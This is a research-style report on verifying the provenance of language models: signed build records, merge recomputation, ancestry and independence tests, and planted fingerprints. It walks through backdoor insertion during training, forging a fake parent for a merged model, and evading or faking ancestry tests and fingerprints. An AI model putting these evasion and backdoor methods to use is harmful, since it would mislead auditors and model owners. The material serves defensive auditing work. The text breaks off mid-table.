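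Suppose attackers take over the cluster where a developer trains X2 and insert a backdoor into the model. The cluster still signs a statement that names the right program and data. An auditor repeats the training on a clean cluster and gets a different digest, but this proves nothing, because the digests would have differed even if nobody had tampered with the original run. Cesarano and Monperrus call this the verifiability gap. They argue that SLSA and in-toto only move the gap, since the auditor now has to trust whoever issued the statement. Google (2025) likewise assumes, in its case for model signing, that nobody has compromised the training infrastructure.

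If auditors check the deterministic steps by repeating them and comparing digests, as Cesarano and Monperrus recommend, only the training step depends on a signed statement. The deterministic steps can include preparing the data, converting file formats and quantizing the weights. Checking them helps against tampering before or after training, such as a backdoor that someone inserts during quantization, but not against the attack on the cluster in the example, which took place during training. To repeat the deterministic steps, auditors also need the inputs and the same versions of the underlying software, since a different driver or library can change the numerical results.

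### Recomputing a merge

Because a merge involves no training, an auditor can check it weight by weight. If a weight is 0.20 in X1 and 0.70 in X2, and their shares are 60% and 40%, the same weight in A must be 0.6 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 0.70 = 0.40. If it is 0.43, A isn't the merge its supplier described. An ordinary computer can repeat this calculation for every weight. For a model with 70 billion parameters, the slow part is downloading A and its two parents, which are about 140 gigabytes each in 16-bit precision. The auditor doesn't have to trust the supplier's build system, because anyone with the same files can check the result.

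The digests match only if the auditor rounds the same way as the supplier. A program that averages in 32-bit precision and then rounds to 16 bits can produce slightly different numbers from one that uses 16 bits throughout. If the digests differ, the auditor can compare the entries one by one. Tiny differences spread over the whole model suggest rounding, while larger ones in a few layers suggest that someone edited or trained A after the merge. An exact match is still better evidence, because a forger could make changes small enough to fall within a tolerance.

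A dishonest supplier could also pass this test by inventing a parent. Suppose the supplier trained A in secret and wants to present it as a merge. They take the genuine X1, compute X2 = (A − 0.6 X1) / 0.4, and publish X2 as somebody's fine-tune. For the entry above, this gives (0.40 − 0.12) / 0.4 = 0.70, the same value as in an honest merge. Apart from rounding, this works for any A with the same shape as X1. The auditor therefore needs separate evidence of where X2 came from, ideally an independent developer's signature from before the merge. Even then, nobody can exactly repeat the training runs that produced X1 and X2.

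### Stronger evidence about training

Secure hardware can sign a statement about training, which makes the statement more credible because the people who run the cluster can't forge it. The main obstacle is scale. According to *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026), full training inside the most widely available trusted execution environments is often impractical because they run on general-purpose processors (CPUs), not GPUs. The paper's design keeps the model's state and the checking program on the secure CPU, sends the heavy computation to an untrusted GPU, and recomputes a random sample of the GPU's work.

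Sampling is much better at catching large frauds than small ones. If the CPU rechecks 1% of the steps, an attacker who falsifies 300 of them has about a 5% chance of escaping detection, because 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. An attacker who needs only one false step escapes detection 99% of the time.

Secure GPUs are improving quickly. In April, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) still described them as limited to work on a single GPU. By August, *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) described systems that encrypt the links between several GPUs and let a remote user verify the whole setup. Cesarano and Monperrus write that attested training does not yet exist at the scale of the largest training runs, which use hundreds or thousands of chips.

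If the hardware's report covers the training program but not the data, poisoned data will go unnoticed. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) proposes zero-knowledge proofs of which data batches and updates went into a fine-tune. An auditor could compare these with a record of the permitted datasets to rule out data from outside the list, but would still have to check whether the listed data was safe.

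Another approach allows reruns to differ within a limit. In Proof-of-Learning, the trainer saves intermediate versions of the model and the data used between them, and a verifier repeats some of these segments and checks that the results are close enough. *SciCheck* (2026) reports that later researchers found ways to construct false logs that pass this check, using less computation than honest training. *SciCheck*'s own scheme first screens every run with a statistical test. It also requires the trainer to commit to the saved versions with a digest after each pass through the data, before the verifier draws the segments to check.

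Any such comparison must allow for the normal variation between honest runs. A backdoor that responds only to a secret phrase may barely change the model's behaviour on other inputs, so its effect on them could fall within that variation.

### From signed parts to a claim about the system

Users rely on the whole service, so someone has to combine the evidence about its parts. *TAIBOM* (Safronov, McCaigue and colleagues, 2025) proposes a Trusted AI Bill of Materials for this. Every dataset, program and set of weights gets a signed, versioned entry with its digest. The entry for a trained system refers to the data, the training program and the resulting weights. The entry for an inference system refers to those weights, through a configuration, and to the software that runs them. A verifier can start from the deployed system and check each signature and digest back to the training data. The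 links also work in the other direction, so if someone finds a vulnerability in a training library, the operator can trace it to every model trained with that library and every system that runs one of those models.

The classes Safronov and colleagues describe cover one model from data to deployment. The operator of the example service would need an inference entry for each of the six models, plus an entry for the service itself that refers to all six and records how they connect. Safronov and colleagues support the proposal mainly by comparing its features with those of SPDX, CycloneDX and model cards (descriptions that developers publish with their models). They also caution that "trusted" does not mean "secure". *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (2026) likewise warns against treating a signed build statement or an inventory as proof that a system is safe.

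Now suppose that the developer of the embedding model never signed it, while the other five models have valid signatures. The operator can no longer claim to have verified the origin of every model in the service. "Five out of six verified" would be true but misleading, because the embedding model influences which passages every answer is based on. The operator can sign the file's digest, but this only fixes which file the operator installed:

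| Evidence for the embedding model | What the operator can claim about it |
|---|---|
| Developer's signature and signed build statement | It came from the named developer, whose build system reported these inputs |
| Developer's signature only | It came from the named developer |
| Operator's signature only | It is the file the operator tested, but its origin is unverified |
| No signature | Its origin is unverified, and so is any match with the tested file |

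A claim about the whole service can't be stronger than the weakest evidence for any of its parts. The operator could still make a narrower claim, such as that the three answer models all came from their named developers. A merged model has the same limit. If X2 has no signature, 40% of the mixture comes from a file of unknown origin, even if A's supplier signs A and publishes a complete and accurate recipe.

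*Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026), a position paper without an empirical study, proposes an automatic gate that checks whatever signatures and statements are available before release, then allows, quarantines or blocks the component. The operator could quarantine the unsigned embedding model until it has passed some tests. *Reusing Assurance Evidence in AI Pipelines* (2026) would tie the results of such tests to the digests of every file used in them, so that the results expire when any of those files changes. This works only if the list of dependencies is complete. If the operator leaves the embedding model off the list, somebody can replace it and the old test results will still appear valid.

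## How can a model's ancestry be tested from the model itself?

A signature can't show that a supplier's account of a model's origin is true. On Hugging Face, developers fill in the field that names a model's parent themselves, and nobody has to check it. *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (Horwitz, Kurer et al., 2025) reports that more than 60% of the site's models had no documentation and fewer than 30% named a parent.

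Model descriptions often name an earlier ancestor instead of the direct parent. An earlier count in *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (2024) covered more than 800,000 models and found that about 60% had no description or one that gave no useful information about the original pretrained model. A manual check of 500 descriptions suggested that fewer than half of the remaining models named their direct parent, because many gave only the root of the family. By that estimate, at most about a fifth of all models had a description that named the direct parent.

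Researchers therefore look for traces of ancestry in the models themselves. Such traces survive because fine-tuning usually changes a model's weights only slightly.

### The dispute over Huawei's Pangu

On 30 June 2025, Huawei released Pangu Pro MoE, a 72-billion-parameter model. Four days later, a group called HonestAGI claimed that Huawei had built it from Qwen2.5-14B, a smaller model by Alibaba. "MoE" stands for mixture of experts, a design in which each token passes through only some parts of the network. A developer can make such a model from an ordinary one by duplicating some of its layers and training the result further, a process called upcycling.

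Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025) set out HonestAGI's case in *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs*. They calculated the standard deviation of the weights in each of the four weight matrices in every attention layer, where a model relates each token to the others. Plotted from the first layer to the last, these numbers form four curves per model. Pangu's curves had correlations of 0.87, 0.93, 0.94 and 0.97 with Qwen's, averaging 0.927.

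A score of 0.927 is unusually high, but it is weaker evidence of shared ancestry than it would be if unrelated models scored about 0. In a comparison of twelve models, most pairs scored between 0.3 and 0.7, probably because developers use similar designs and training methods. Pairs within Alibaba's Qwen family ranged from 0.4 to 0.9. The usual significance test for a correlation doesn't help here, because it compares the score with zero and would flag many unrelated pairs as well. Twelve models are also too few to show how often two separately trained models would score above 0.9.

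As further evidence, HonestAGI reported that the curves stayed similar in a model that Alibaba is known to have upcycled from one of its own models. TMTPost (2025) reports that HonestAGI also found a Qwen copyright notice in the code that Huawei released with Pangu.

Huawei denied the claim on 5 July. According to The Decoder, its research lab said it had trained the model from scratch on Huawei's own Ascend chips. Yicai's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM* adds that the lab acknowledged using other developers' open-source code, which it said it did in line with the relevant standards. Reused code could explain the copyright notice, since a developer can reuse the code that runs a model without reusing its weights. It explains the curves less well, although Qwen models that share code and training methods sometimes reached 0.9 too. HonestAGI's analysis is no longer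 on GitHub, though an archived copy survives. The public evidence doesn't settle who is right.

### Testing for independent starting weights

To judge a similarity score, one needs to know what scores unrelated models would get. Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, found a way to calculate this without collecting any unrelated models. Their null hypothesis, the assumption that the test tries to reject, is that the two sets of weights are statistically independent:

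H₀: θ₁ ⊥ θ₂

Two models count as independent if their developers started the training runs from separately drawn random weights, regardless of the training data. They still count as independent if both learned from exactly the same text, or if one learned from the other's answers.

The test relies on the arbitrary order of the hidden units in a layer, the same property that makes separately trained models hard to merge. In the models that Zhu and colleagues mostly studied, part of each layer computes

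f(x) = D(σ(Gx) ⊙ Ux)

where G, U and D are matrices of weights, σ is a fixed function and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. Each hidden unit has a row in G, a row in U and a column in D. If someone swaps two units in all three matrices, the output stays the same.

The argument then goes as follows:

1. Before training, every order of the units is equally likely, because the program draws each unit's weights in the same way.
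2. Standard training methods treat all units alike. Shuffling the units before training would therefore give the same trained model with its units shuffled, or A(π(θ⁰)) = π(A(θ⁰)), where θ⁰ stands for the starting weights, A for training and π for the shuffle.
3. A shuffled copy of the trained model is therefore exactly as likely as the original. Statisticians call such copies exchangeable.
4. If the second model is independent of the first, it has no reason to resemble the original more than the shuffled copies. The original's similarity score is equally likely to take any rank among theirs.

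Suppose an auditor makes T shuffled copies of X and compares each of them with B. The p-value, which is the chance of a result at least this extreme if the models are independent, is

p = (1 + number of copies at least as similar to B as X is) / (T + 1)

The auditor can run this test without repeating any training. If the auditor makes 99 copies and none is as similar to B as X is, p is 0.01.

A much smaller p-value would require a huge number of copies, so Zhu and colleagues also developed a shortcut. They pair each unit in one model with a similar unit in the other and check whether the pairs keep the original order. In a layer with four units, if units 1, 2, 3 and 4 pair with 1, 2, 3 and 4, the rank correlation is 1. If they pair with 3, 1, 4 and 2, it is 0. For independent models every order is equally likely, so a standard formula turns the correlation into a p-value. Real layers have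 thousands of units, so a close match in order is extremely unlikely by chance. Each layer can be shuffled separately, so the layers' p-values are independent and a standard method can combine them.

Zhu and colleagues tried this on 21 public models that share the architecture of Meta's Llama 7B, which gave 210 pairs. The test recognised all 69 related pairs. These are some of the results for Llama 2:

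| Model compared with Llama 2 7B | Related? | p-value from weights | p-value from activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Llama 7B | No | 0.60 | 0.25 |
| Amber | No | 0.36 | 0.88 |
| CodeLlama | Yes | about 10⁻³⁰⁸ or less | about 10⁻³⁰⁸ or less |
| Llemma | Yes | about 10⁻³⁰⁸ or less | about 10⁻³⁰⁸ or less |

Activations are the numbers a model computes internally while processing a text. The p-values for related pairs were too small for the computer's standard number format. Llemma's result is impressive because it was trained on 750 billion more tokens after Llama 2, over a third as many as Llama 2 itself was trained on. The test also linked Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, to Llama 2 70B.

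The p-values of unrelated pairs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so a threshold of 0.05 would wrongly flag about seven of the 141 unrelated pairs. Anyone who scans many models should use a much stricter threshold, which would still miss few related pairs because their p-values were far below it.

The guarantee against false alarms needs assumptions about only one of the two models, so X's developer can rely on it without trusting B's supplier. But a large p-value doesn't rule out that B was derived from X. If the supplier made B by fine-tuning X and then shuffling the hidden units, the shuffling wouldn't change the model's outputs, but the test would no longer detect the connection.

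### Aligning the hidden units

Zhu and colleagues designed another version of the test for this disguise. It pairs the units twice, once by G's activations and once by U's, and compares the two pairings with each other instead of with the original order. Suppose B's supplier shuffles four units into the order 3, 1, 4, 2. To keep B working, the supplier has to shuffle G and U in the same way, so both pairings come out as 3, 1, 4, 2, and the match reveals B's connection to X. If B were unrelated to X, the two pairings would match only by chance.

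This version doesn't give exact p-values, because Zhu and colleagues only conjecture that shuffling G but not U must change the output, and they can't list every other way to change the weights without changing what the model does. They instead checked the test on the 141 unrelated pairs, where the results were spread roughly evenly between 0 and 1, as real p-values would be. Every related pair scored close to zero.

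They also checked whether shared training data could cause a false alarm. They trained two models on the same dataset, with different starting weights and data order, and compared them at four points with several versions of the test. Most results were unremarkable. The aligned test gave 0.027 at the last point, but one low value among so many isn't surprising. The runs stopped at 18 billion tokens, less than 1% of what Llama 2 was trained on, so this is limited evidence about fully trained models. The exact tests don't depend on this check, because their guarantee holds for any training data.

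The aligned test also worked against a fairly strong attack. Zhu and colleagues took Vicuna, a fine-tune of Llama 2, and replaced the part of each layer that the test examines, one layer at a time. They trained each replacement, which was twice as wide and started from random weights, to imitate the original part. The test still linked every replacement to Llama 2. The replacements contained none of the old weights, so similar units must have formed again through imitation.

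Since the aligned test doesn't need models of the same size, it can also show where a layer came from. Meta made Llama 3.2 3B by pruning Llama 3.1 8B, which involved removing parts of the larger model and training the rest further. Zhu and colleagues compared the 28 layers of the small model with the 32 of the large one and worked out which layers Meta had kept. They also estimated which hidden units had survived in a layer that Meta had cut from 14,336 units to 8,192. An auditor could use the same approach on a supplier who had copied only half of X.

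*Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology* (2025) describes another test that works across different layer counts and tokenizers. It also produces extremely small p-values, because the evidence grows with the square of the model's width.

Neither approach can yet reconstruct a family tree. In the example service, B and X1 are both fine-tunes of X, so a test would find them related even though neither descends from the other. A test on B and X shows that they are related, but the auditor needs other evidence, such as a dated signature, to show that X came first. Model A, a merge, would match X, X1 and X2, so finding its direct parents takes other methods.

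### A scanner for public models

Bin Adil and Aamir (2026), in *modelDNA*, a two-author preprint, present a tool that compares a public model with 37 well-known base models. It downloads only 100 to 300 megabytes of a model with 7 billion parameters, instead of about 15 gigabytes. The tool chooses the sampled positions from the layer and the type of matrix, so it reads the same positions in every model of the same shape. It then compares four signals:

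| Signal | What the tool compares | Changes it can survive |
|---|---|---|
| Spread curves | Standard deviation of the weights in each layer, as in the Pangu analysis | Fine-tuning and further pretraining |
| Short vectors | Scaling factors and offsets in each layer | Heavy further training |
| Sampled weights | About half a million weights for each type of matrix | Fine-tuning |
| Singular values | How strongly each sampled matrix stretches its input in different directions | Shuffling or rotating the units |

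A formula combines the signals into a probability. The tool names a parent only if the probability is at least 0.90. Between 0.50 and 0.90, it reports the evidence as suggestive but unresolved. It doesn't choose between two candidates from the same family if their probabilities differ by 0.03 or less. If it can't measure a signal, it substitutes that signal's average for unrelated pairs, so that missing data won't look like a match. Bin Adil and Aamir chose these rules because they consider a false accusation worse than a missed relative. They also made the tool print the scores of unrelated pairs next to every result, with the Pangu dispute in mind.

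The preprint reports tests of the tool on 15 models whose publishers document their parents. Two were left out of the scoring because the tool was expected to abstain on them. For the other 13, the tool ranked the true parent first among eight candidates every time, with a probability of at least 0.94. The highest score among 107 wrong pairs was 0.66. That should count as unresolved because it falls between 0.50 and 0.90, although the preprint describes that range as empty.

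Bin Adil and Aamir acknowledge that this was a small test of their own tool. With no errors in 107 pairs, the true rate of false matches could still be as high as 3%. Each scan involves up to 37 comparisons, so even a 1% rate would produce a false match in about three in ten scans of that size, if the errors were independent. Bin Adil and Aamir also fitted the formula on artificial models and warn against taking the exact probabilities literally.

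The tool found the right parent for Nous-Hermes, a light fine-tune of Llama 2, but mistook the model for a quantized copy because its weights had barely changed. It reported no match for SOLAR-10.7B, whose developers had expanded a 32-layer model to 48 layers, because it can't yet align models of different depths. Bin Adil and Aamir had expected this failure, but it means a supplier can't use "no match" as proof that a model is original.

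### Tests that use activations or answers

Some tests compare what two models compute from the same texts, rather than their weights. These tests also need scores from unrelated pairs of models for comparison. In *From Representations to Computational Trajectories*, Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined a common similarity score for activations, which runs from 0 to 1. Two sets of random noise scored 0.976 when each set had 200 samples of 8,192 numbers. A standard correction reduced this score to 0.001.

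Even after the correction, seven separately trained language models had an average similarity of 0.69, and no pair scored below 0.61. REEF, an earlier test that uses the score, treats pairs below 0.5 as unrelated, so it would not classify any of these pairs as unrelated. When Tang and colleagues gave the same seven architectures random weights, the average fell to 0.46. Training therefore seems to make unrelated models more alike. Tang and colleagues propose comparing how activations change from layer to layer instead, and report that this separates related from unrelated models more clearly.

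If an outside company runs the model, an auditor may see only its answers. *Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) looks for shared mistakes, much as a teacher might notice that two pupils gave the same strange wrong answer in an exam. It starts with multiple-choice questions and keeps those for which the source model confidently picks the same wrong answer however the options are ordered. It drops mistakes that unrelated models often make, then puts the remaining questions to the model being tested and counts how often that model makes the same mistakes.

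Carefully chosen questions distinguish related models from unrelated ones much better than random questions do. On 40 random questions, the chat version of Qwen2.5-7B matched its base model 32 times, and an unrelated model did so 21 times. On 40 selected questions, the counts were 39 and 10.

Zhang and colleagues tested 770 pairs drawn from 56 public models. With the threshold set so that 1% of unrelated pairs were wrongly flagged, the method recognised 87.8% of the related pairs. If an auditor checked 1,000 models, of which 50 descended from X, the method would correctly flag about 44 and wrongly flag nine or ten others, so nearly a fifth of the flagged models would be unrelated to X. The method would therefore be more useful for choosing which models to investigate further than for proving that a particular model descends from X.

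The auditor also needs the source model's scores for each option, but only text from the suspect. The questions also have to reach the suspect. A user of the example service couldn't test B this way, because the router might send some questions to A or C.

### Shared data can look like shared ancestry

Output tests can confuse a common parent with common training data. In *TokenPrint*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) gave 32 models 250 short prompts and compared each model's 20 most likely next tokens. They read these tokens from a layer near the end of the network, though the final output also works. To correct for words that are common everywhere, they subtracted the overlap between answers to different prompts.

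| How the two models are related | Overlap | Overlap after correction | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical training data, separate starting weights | 0.48 | 0.35 | 3 |
| Fine-tune and its base model | 0.39 | 0.33 | 3 |
| Larger and smaller models of one family | 0.38 | 0.28 | 36 |
| Successive generations from one developer | 0.37 | 0.25 | 30 |
| No known connection | 0.22 | 0.17 | 418 |

Models trained on the same data but sharing no weights overlapped more than fine-tunes did with their base models. The top two rows contain only three pairs each, and the three fine-tunes had been heavily retrained. Lighter fine-tunes can be much closer to their base. For instance, Qwen2.5-32B and its chat version overlapped by 0.81.

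The effect of shared data seems real, because Wu and colleagues also found it in other organizations' models trained on the Pile, a public collection of text. One of these models had a different type of architecture, but its corrected overlap with the original models was still 0.43, compared with 0.15 for models with no documented relationship.

A weight test and an output test can give opposite results on the same pair of models and both be right. If two models had separate starting weights but learned from the same text, the weight test should treat them as independent, while the output test may show a strong resemblance. Separate starting weights also don't prove that the models make different mistakes, which is what matters when they vote.

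### Deliberate disguise

Someone who wants to hide a model's ancestry can target whatever a test measures. Shuffling or rotating the units defeats three of modelDNA's four signals. The fourth, which uses singular values, still works, and the tool reports a mismatch between the signals as suspicious. But Bin Adil and Aamir point to published attacks that defeat fingerprints previously considered robust, and they don't claim to catch an opponent who can retrain the model extensively. Stemma's reported results assume that the supplier hasn't adapted the model to evade the test. A supplier who recognised its questions could change the model's answers, so an auditor would have to keep the questions secret.

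A supplier might also want to fake a connection to X, and the simpler independence test is vulnerable to this. The supplier could take an unrelated model of the same shape, pair its hidden units with the most similar ones in X, and rearrange them into X's order. The pairs would then line up perfectly and the p-value would be tiny, even though the model inherited no weights from X. The test would be right in a narrow sense, because the two files are no longer independent once the supplier has used X to choose the order. The aligned test should resist this trick, since moving whole units doesn't make the pairings from G and U agree.

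### Distillation

If a distilled student starts from its own random weights, the independence test should classify it as independent of its teacher. Bin Adil and Aamir likewise state that no weight-based method can detect distillation.

Many student models have two kinds of ancestor, the base model they start from and the teacher model whose answers they are trained on. DeepSeek made its R1 distillations by training existing Qwen and Llama models on answers from its own model, R1. A test that compares weights could link such a student to its base but not to R1.

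Output tests might detect a teacher's influence, but they have trouble identifying even the base model. Wu and colleagues ranked 33 candidates by their similarity to each of five R1 distillations. The true base came first once and second four times, usually behind a close relative. When they removed the true base from the list, another model by the same developer came first every time. The best match may therefore be only a relative of the true base.

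Suppose C's developer had started from random weights and secretly trained C on X's answers. The example service's record would still list C as the product of its own training run, and a weight test would support this. An output test might show that C and X are unusually similar, but training on the same websites could also cause that. An auditor would need to see C's training data to tell which was the cause.

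## How can the parents of a merged model be identified?

A test that compares two models at a time can't show which of model A's relatives went into the merge, or in what proportions. But someone who has the weights of A and of its possible parents can try to infer both from those weights.

### How the merging methods differ

Task arithmetic is the general merging recipe without any transformation of the parents' updates:

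W = B + Σᵢ λᵢ (Wᵢ − B)

Here B stands for the base model's weights, Wᵢ for those of parent i, and λᵢ for that parent's share. The update Wᵢ − B is also called a task vector. Collecting terms gives the base a coefficient of 1 − Σᵢ λᵢ, so the coefficients of the base and the parents always add up to one.

The other common methods depart from this formula in small ways:

| Method | Difference from task arithmetic |
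|---|---|
| Linear averaging | The parents' shares add up to one, so the base drops out |
| SLERP | Follows an arc between two parents instead of a straight line |
| TIES | Drops each parent's smallest changes, picks a direction for each weight and ignores parents that moved it the other way |
| DARE | Drops a random part of each parent's changes and enlarges the rest to compensate |

For SLERP the difference hardly matters. Bin Adil and Aamir note that the parents of a merge usually have a cosine similarity of at least 0.99, which means the angle between them is at most about eight degrees. At the midpoint of an eight-degree arc, SLERP gives each parent a weight of about 0.501, compared with 0.500 in a linear average.

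TIES and DARE change individual weights more noticeably. Bin Adil and Aamir argue that both still follow the linear formula on average, so the departures look like noise and don't bias the estimated proportions. Their argument is convincing for DARE, which drops changes at random and compensates for the loss. It is less convincing for TIES, because a parent that often disagrees with the others would systematically lose influence.

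### Solving for the proportions

modelDNA samples the same positions in every model of the same shape, so if every weight in A is 0.6 times the corresponding weight in X1 plus 0.4 times the one in X2, the same is true of every sampled weight. The tool can therefore estimate the proportions from the samples alone. It uses least squares, which picks the proportions that minimize the sum of the squared differences between the predicted and actual weights.

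Three weights are enough to show the method:

| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 1.00 | 2.00 | −1.00 |
| Parent 1 | 1.10 | 2.00 | −0.98 |
| Parent 2 | 1.00 | 2.08 | −1.04 |
| Merged model | 1.05 | 2.024 | −1.002 |

Subtracting the base from the other rows gives task vectors of (0.10, 0, 0.02) for parent 1 and (0, 0.08, −0.04) for parent 2, and a merged difference of (0.05, 0.024, −0.002). Only parent 1 changed the first weight, so its share is 0.05 / 0.10 = 0.5. Only parent 2 changed the second, so its share is 0.024 / 0.08 = 0.3. These shares also give the correct difference for the third weight, since 0.5 × 0.02 − 0.3 × 0.04 = −0.002. The remaining 0.2 is the base's share.

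It might seem simpler to skip the subtraction and fit the merged model directly to the other three rows. With exact numbers this gives the same answer, but it is very sensitive to noise. Suppose rounding turns the merged model's third weight from −1.002 into −1.001:

| Fit | Base | Parent 1 | Parent 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True recipe | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Direct fit | 0.02 | 0.55 | 0.425 |
| Fit with weights that must sum to one | 0.203 | 0.502 | 0.295 |

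Changing one weight by 0.001 has almost removed the base from the direct fit. The base and the two parents have nearly identical weights, with cosines above 0.998, so the fit can shift a large amount from one to another with little effect on the prediction. The direct fit's proportions add up to 0.995 instead of 1, and the missing half a percent of the base is large compared with the small changes that distinguish the parents.

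Requiring a sum of one rules this out. If x₀ is the base and y the merged model, the problem becomes

y − x₀ ≈ Σᵢ βᵢ (xᵢ − x₀)

which involves only task vectors. Separate fine-tunes tend to change a model in unrelated directions, so their task vectors are nearly perpendicular and easy to tell apart. In the example their cosine is about −0.09.

The candidates must include the base model unless the parents' shares add up to one. If the base is left out in the example, the best fit is 0.59 for parent 1 and 0.41 for parent 2, which looks like an ordinary merge recipe.

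### Deciding whether a model is a merge

Least squares returns proportions for any model, including one that isn't a merge. A close fit alone is weak evidence of a merge, because models from one family are so similar that almost any mixture of them fits closely. The tool therefore measures the fraction of the best single candidate's error that mixing several candidates removes. According to Bin Adil and Aamir, an exact merge scores near 1 and a merge fine-tuned afterwards scores about 0.4. An ordinary fine-tune compared with its siblings scores about 0.25, so the tool reports a merge only at 0.30 or above.

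A rough geometric calculation gives the same 0.25 that Bin Adil and Aamir attribute to chance. Suppose three fine-tunes changed the same base in perpendicular directions, each ending at a squared distance of 1 from it. The squared distance between any two is then 2, while the squared distance from the midpoint of two to the third is 1.5. Averaging two of the models therefore removes a quarter of the squared distance to the third, even though neither contributed to it.

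If the tool uses squared distances, three unrelated siblings would remove a third of the mismatch, enough to pass the threshold. Including the base prevents this, because the base is only 1 away from each fine-tune and no mixture comes closer. A long list of candidates should therefore include the base.

The tool rejects merges that change the number of layers, such as those that stack layers from two parents. If two candidates' task vectors have a correlation above 0.95, it warns that it can't reliably separate their contributions. It also flags negative proportions. These can be genuine, because developers sometimes subtract a task vector to remove a behaviour, but they can also result from candidates that are too similar.

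Someone has to suspect a merge before using this method. The tool's standard scan flags a possible merge only when a model matches base models from two different families. Merging generally works only within a family, so the scan would miss most ordinary merges.

### Three models with known histories

Bin Adil and Aamir tested the method on two merges whose makers had published their recipes, and on one descendant of a merge.

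NeuralPipe-7B-slerp combines two fine-tunes of Mistral 7B in proportions that vary from layer to layer. One parent's share rises unevenly from 0 to 1 in the attention matrices and falls from 1 to 0 in the other large matrices. When the tool fitted each layer separately, its estimates followed the published attention curve with a correlation of 0.999 and a maximum error of 0.048. For the other matrices, the correlation was 0.970, and the main error was in the first layer, where the two parents are so similar that the merged weights contain almost no information about their shares.

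The fit for the whole model gave 0.644 and 0.356 and removed 78% of the mismatch. But both published curves average 0.5 across the layers. The difference probably arises because least squares gives more influence to layers where the parents differ most. A single pair of numbers describes this recipe poorly, so an auditor checking a published recipe should compare it layer by layer.

Monarch-7B is a DARE-TIES merge, which combines DARE's random dropping with TIES's choice of directions. Its maker combined three parents with shares of 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30. The tool estimated 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291, with −0.01 for the base, so each parent's estimate was within 0.011 of its actual share.

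The tool nevertheless labelled Monarch-7B ambiguous, because mixing the parents removed only 21.9% of the mismatch. DARE had kept a random 60% of each parent's changes, which added noise about as large as the changes. Two of the parents also had task vectors with a correlation of 0.987. A threshold low enough to accept this merge would also accept ordinary fine-tunes that score 0.25. Bin Adil and Aamir suggest looking at the pattern of the leftover errors instead, because errors from DARE should be related to the parents' changes, while errors from later fine-tuning should not.

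The third model, AlphaMonarch-7B, descends from Monarch-7B alone. Given Monarch-7B and two decoys, the tool assigned all the weight to Monarch-7B and reported a single parent. When the candidate list contained earlier ancestors but not Monarch-7B, the tool gave one of them a share of 0.44. It didn't report a merge, but someone who looked only at the shares could have mistaken them for the proportions used in one.

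These results are promising, but they cover only two merges, both from the Mistral family. A supplier could also compute a fake parent from A itself that fits well, so the auditor still needs dated evidence that the parents existed before A.

### Fingerprints planted by the owner

A thief who merges someone's model into a commercial service is unlikely to publish the weights. Owners can prepare for this before release by training the model to give a secret response to a secret prompt, which is essentially a harmless backdoor. They can later send the prompt to a suspected copy and look for the response.

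Merging can dilute the secret behaviour until it disappears, and the owner doesn't know which models a thief will add. Yamabe, Waseda and colleagues (2024), in *MERGEPRINT*, handle this by training on a simulated merge:

θ̃ = θ_b + α(θ_o − θ_b)

where θ_b is the base and θ_o the owner's model. With α = 0.1, this keeps only a tenth of the owner's changes. If the response still appears after so much dilution, it has a good chance of appearing in a real merge. The method first searches for a prompt that already makes the chosen response more likely in the owner's model but not in the base. It then adjusts the owner's weights until the diluted model gives the response. Both steps together take less than ten minutes.

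Yamabe and colleagues made WizardMath, a mathematics fine-tune of Llama 2 7B, respond to a secret prompt with the word "transformer", then merged it with Llama 2's chat version. This fingerprint still worked when WizardMath's share of the merged model was 10%, while two older kinds had almost vanished at 50%. They also planted a different word in the chat model and merged both models with a third, and each secret prompt still produced its own response. The seven other models they checked never produced the planted response, and WizardMath's scores on standard tests changed by an average of 0.15 points.

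They then merged WizardMath with up to six other models in equal shares. The fingerprint survived in every case except a TIES merge that included Swallow-7B, the last model they added. Swallow-7B is a version of Llama 2 trained much further on Japanese text, which may explain the failure. TIES chooses a direction for each weight, and if the Japanese training changed the weights a lot, those changes could have outweighed the small ones that held the fingerprint. A thief who knew this could choose a merging method and extra models to remove the fingerprint.

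The secret prompt in that experiment was 174 characters of mostly gibberish. Replacing 5% of the characters at random cut the success rate to 46%, and replacing 20% cut it to zero. This sensitivity makes the prompt hard to guess, but a service could defeat the check accidentally by rewriting its users' questions, or deliberately by filtering out gibberish.

Nasery, Hayase and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, use prompts that look like normal questions. They also plant far more of them, because the owner may have to reveal a prompt to prove a claim, and other thieves can then block it. Training a model to answer an ordinary question with a random word damages the model, so they choose a word that is unusual but plausible. The method ranks the possible next words by probability, skips the top words that together account for 80%, and picks one of the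 next three at random. They planted 24,576 prompt-and-word pairs in Llama 3.1 8B with little loss of performance.

Having many fingerprints also makes a partial match more convincing. With M fingerprints, each chosen from k words, the chance that an unrelated model matches more than m of them is at most

exp(−(2/M)(m − M/k)²)

If k is 3 and the owner requires more than 6 matches out of 10, this limit is 24%, which is too high to count as proof. If the owner requires more than 60 out of 100, the limit is less than one in a million. An owner with 100 fingerprints could therefore lose over a third of them and still have strong evidence.

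Nasery and colleagues fine-tuned the model on instruction data and found that their fingerprints lasted better than earlier designs. Merging changes a model in a different way. Having many fingerprints would help if merging removed only some of them, but not if it weakened them all equally.

### Why similarity doesn't give proportions

Two methods from 2026 look for a model's existing traits instead of planting new ones, and both need access to the suspect model's internal activations. *ATTNDIFF* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) changes one word in a prompt, for example from "never" to "always", and records how the model's attention shifts. It repeats this for 60 pairs of prompts and compares the pattern with that of a possible parent. TrFP (Tang and colleagues, 2026) compares how activations change from layer to layer.

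Both teams tested a merge of the same three parents, shisa-gamma-7b-v1, WizardMath-7B-1.1 and Abel-7B-002:

| | AttnDiff | TrFP |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the three parents | 0.973, 0.956 and 0.9996 | 0.81 on average |
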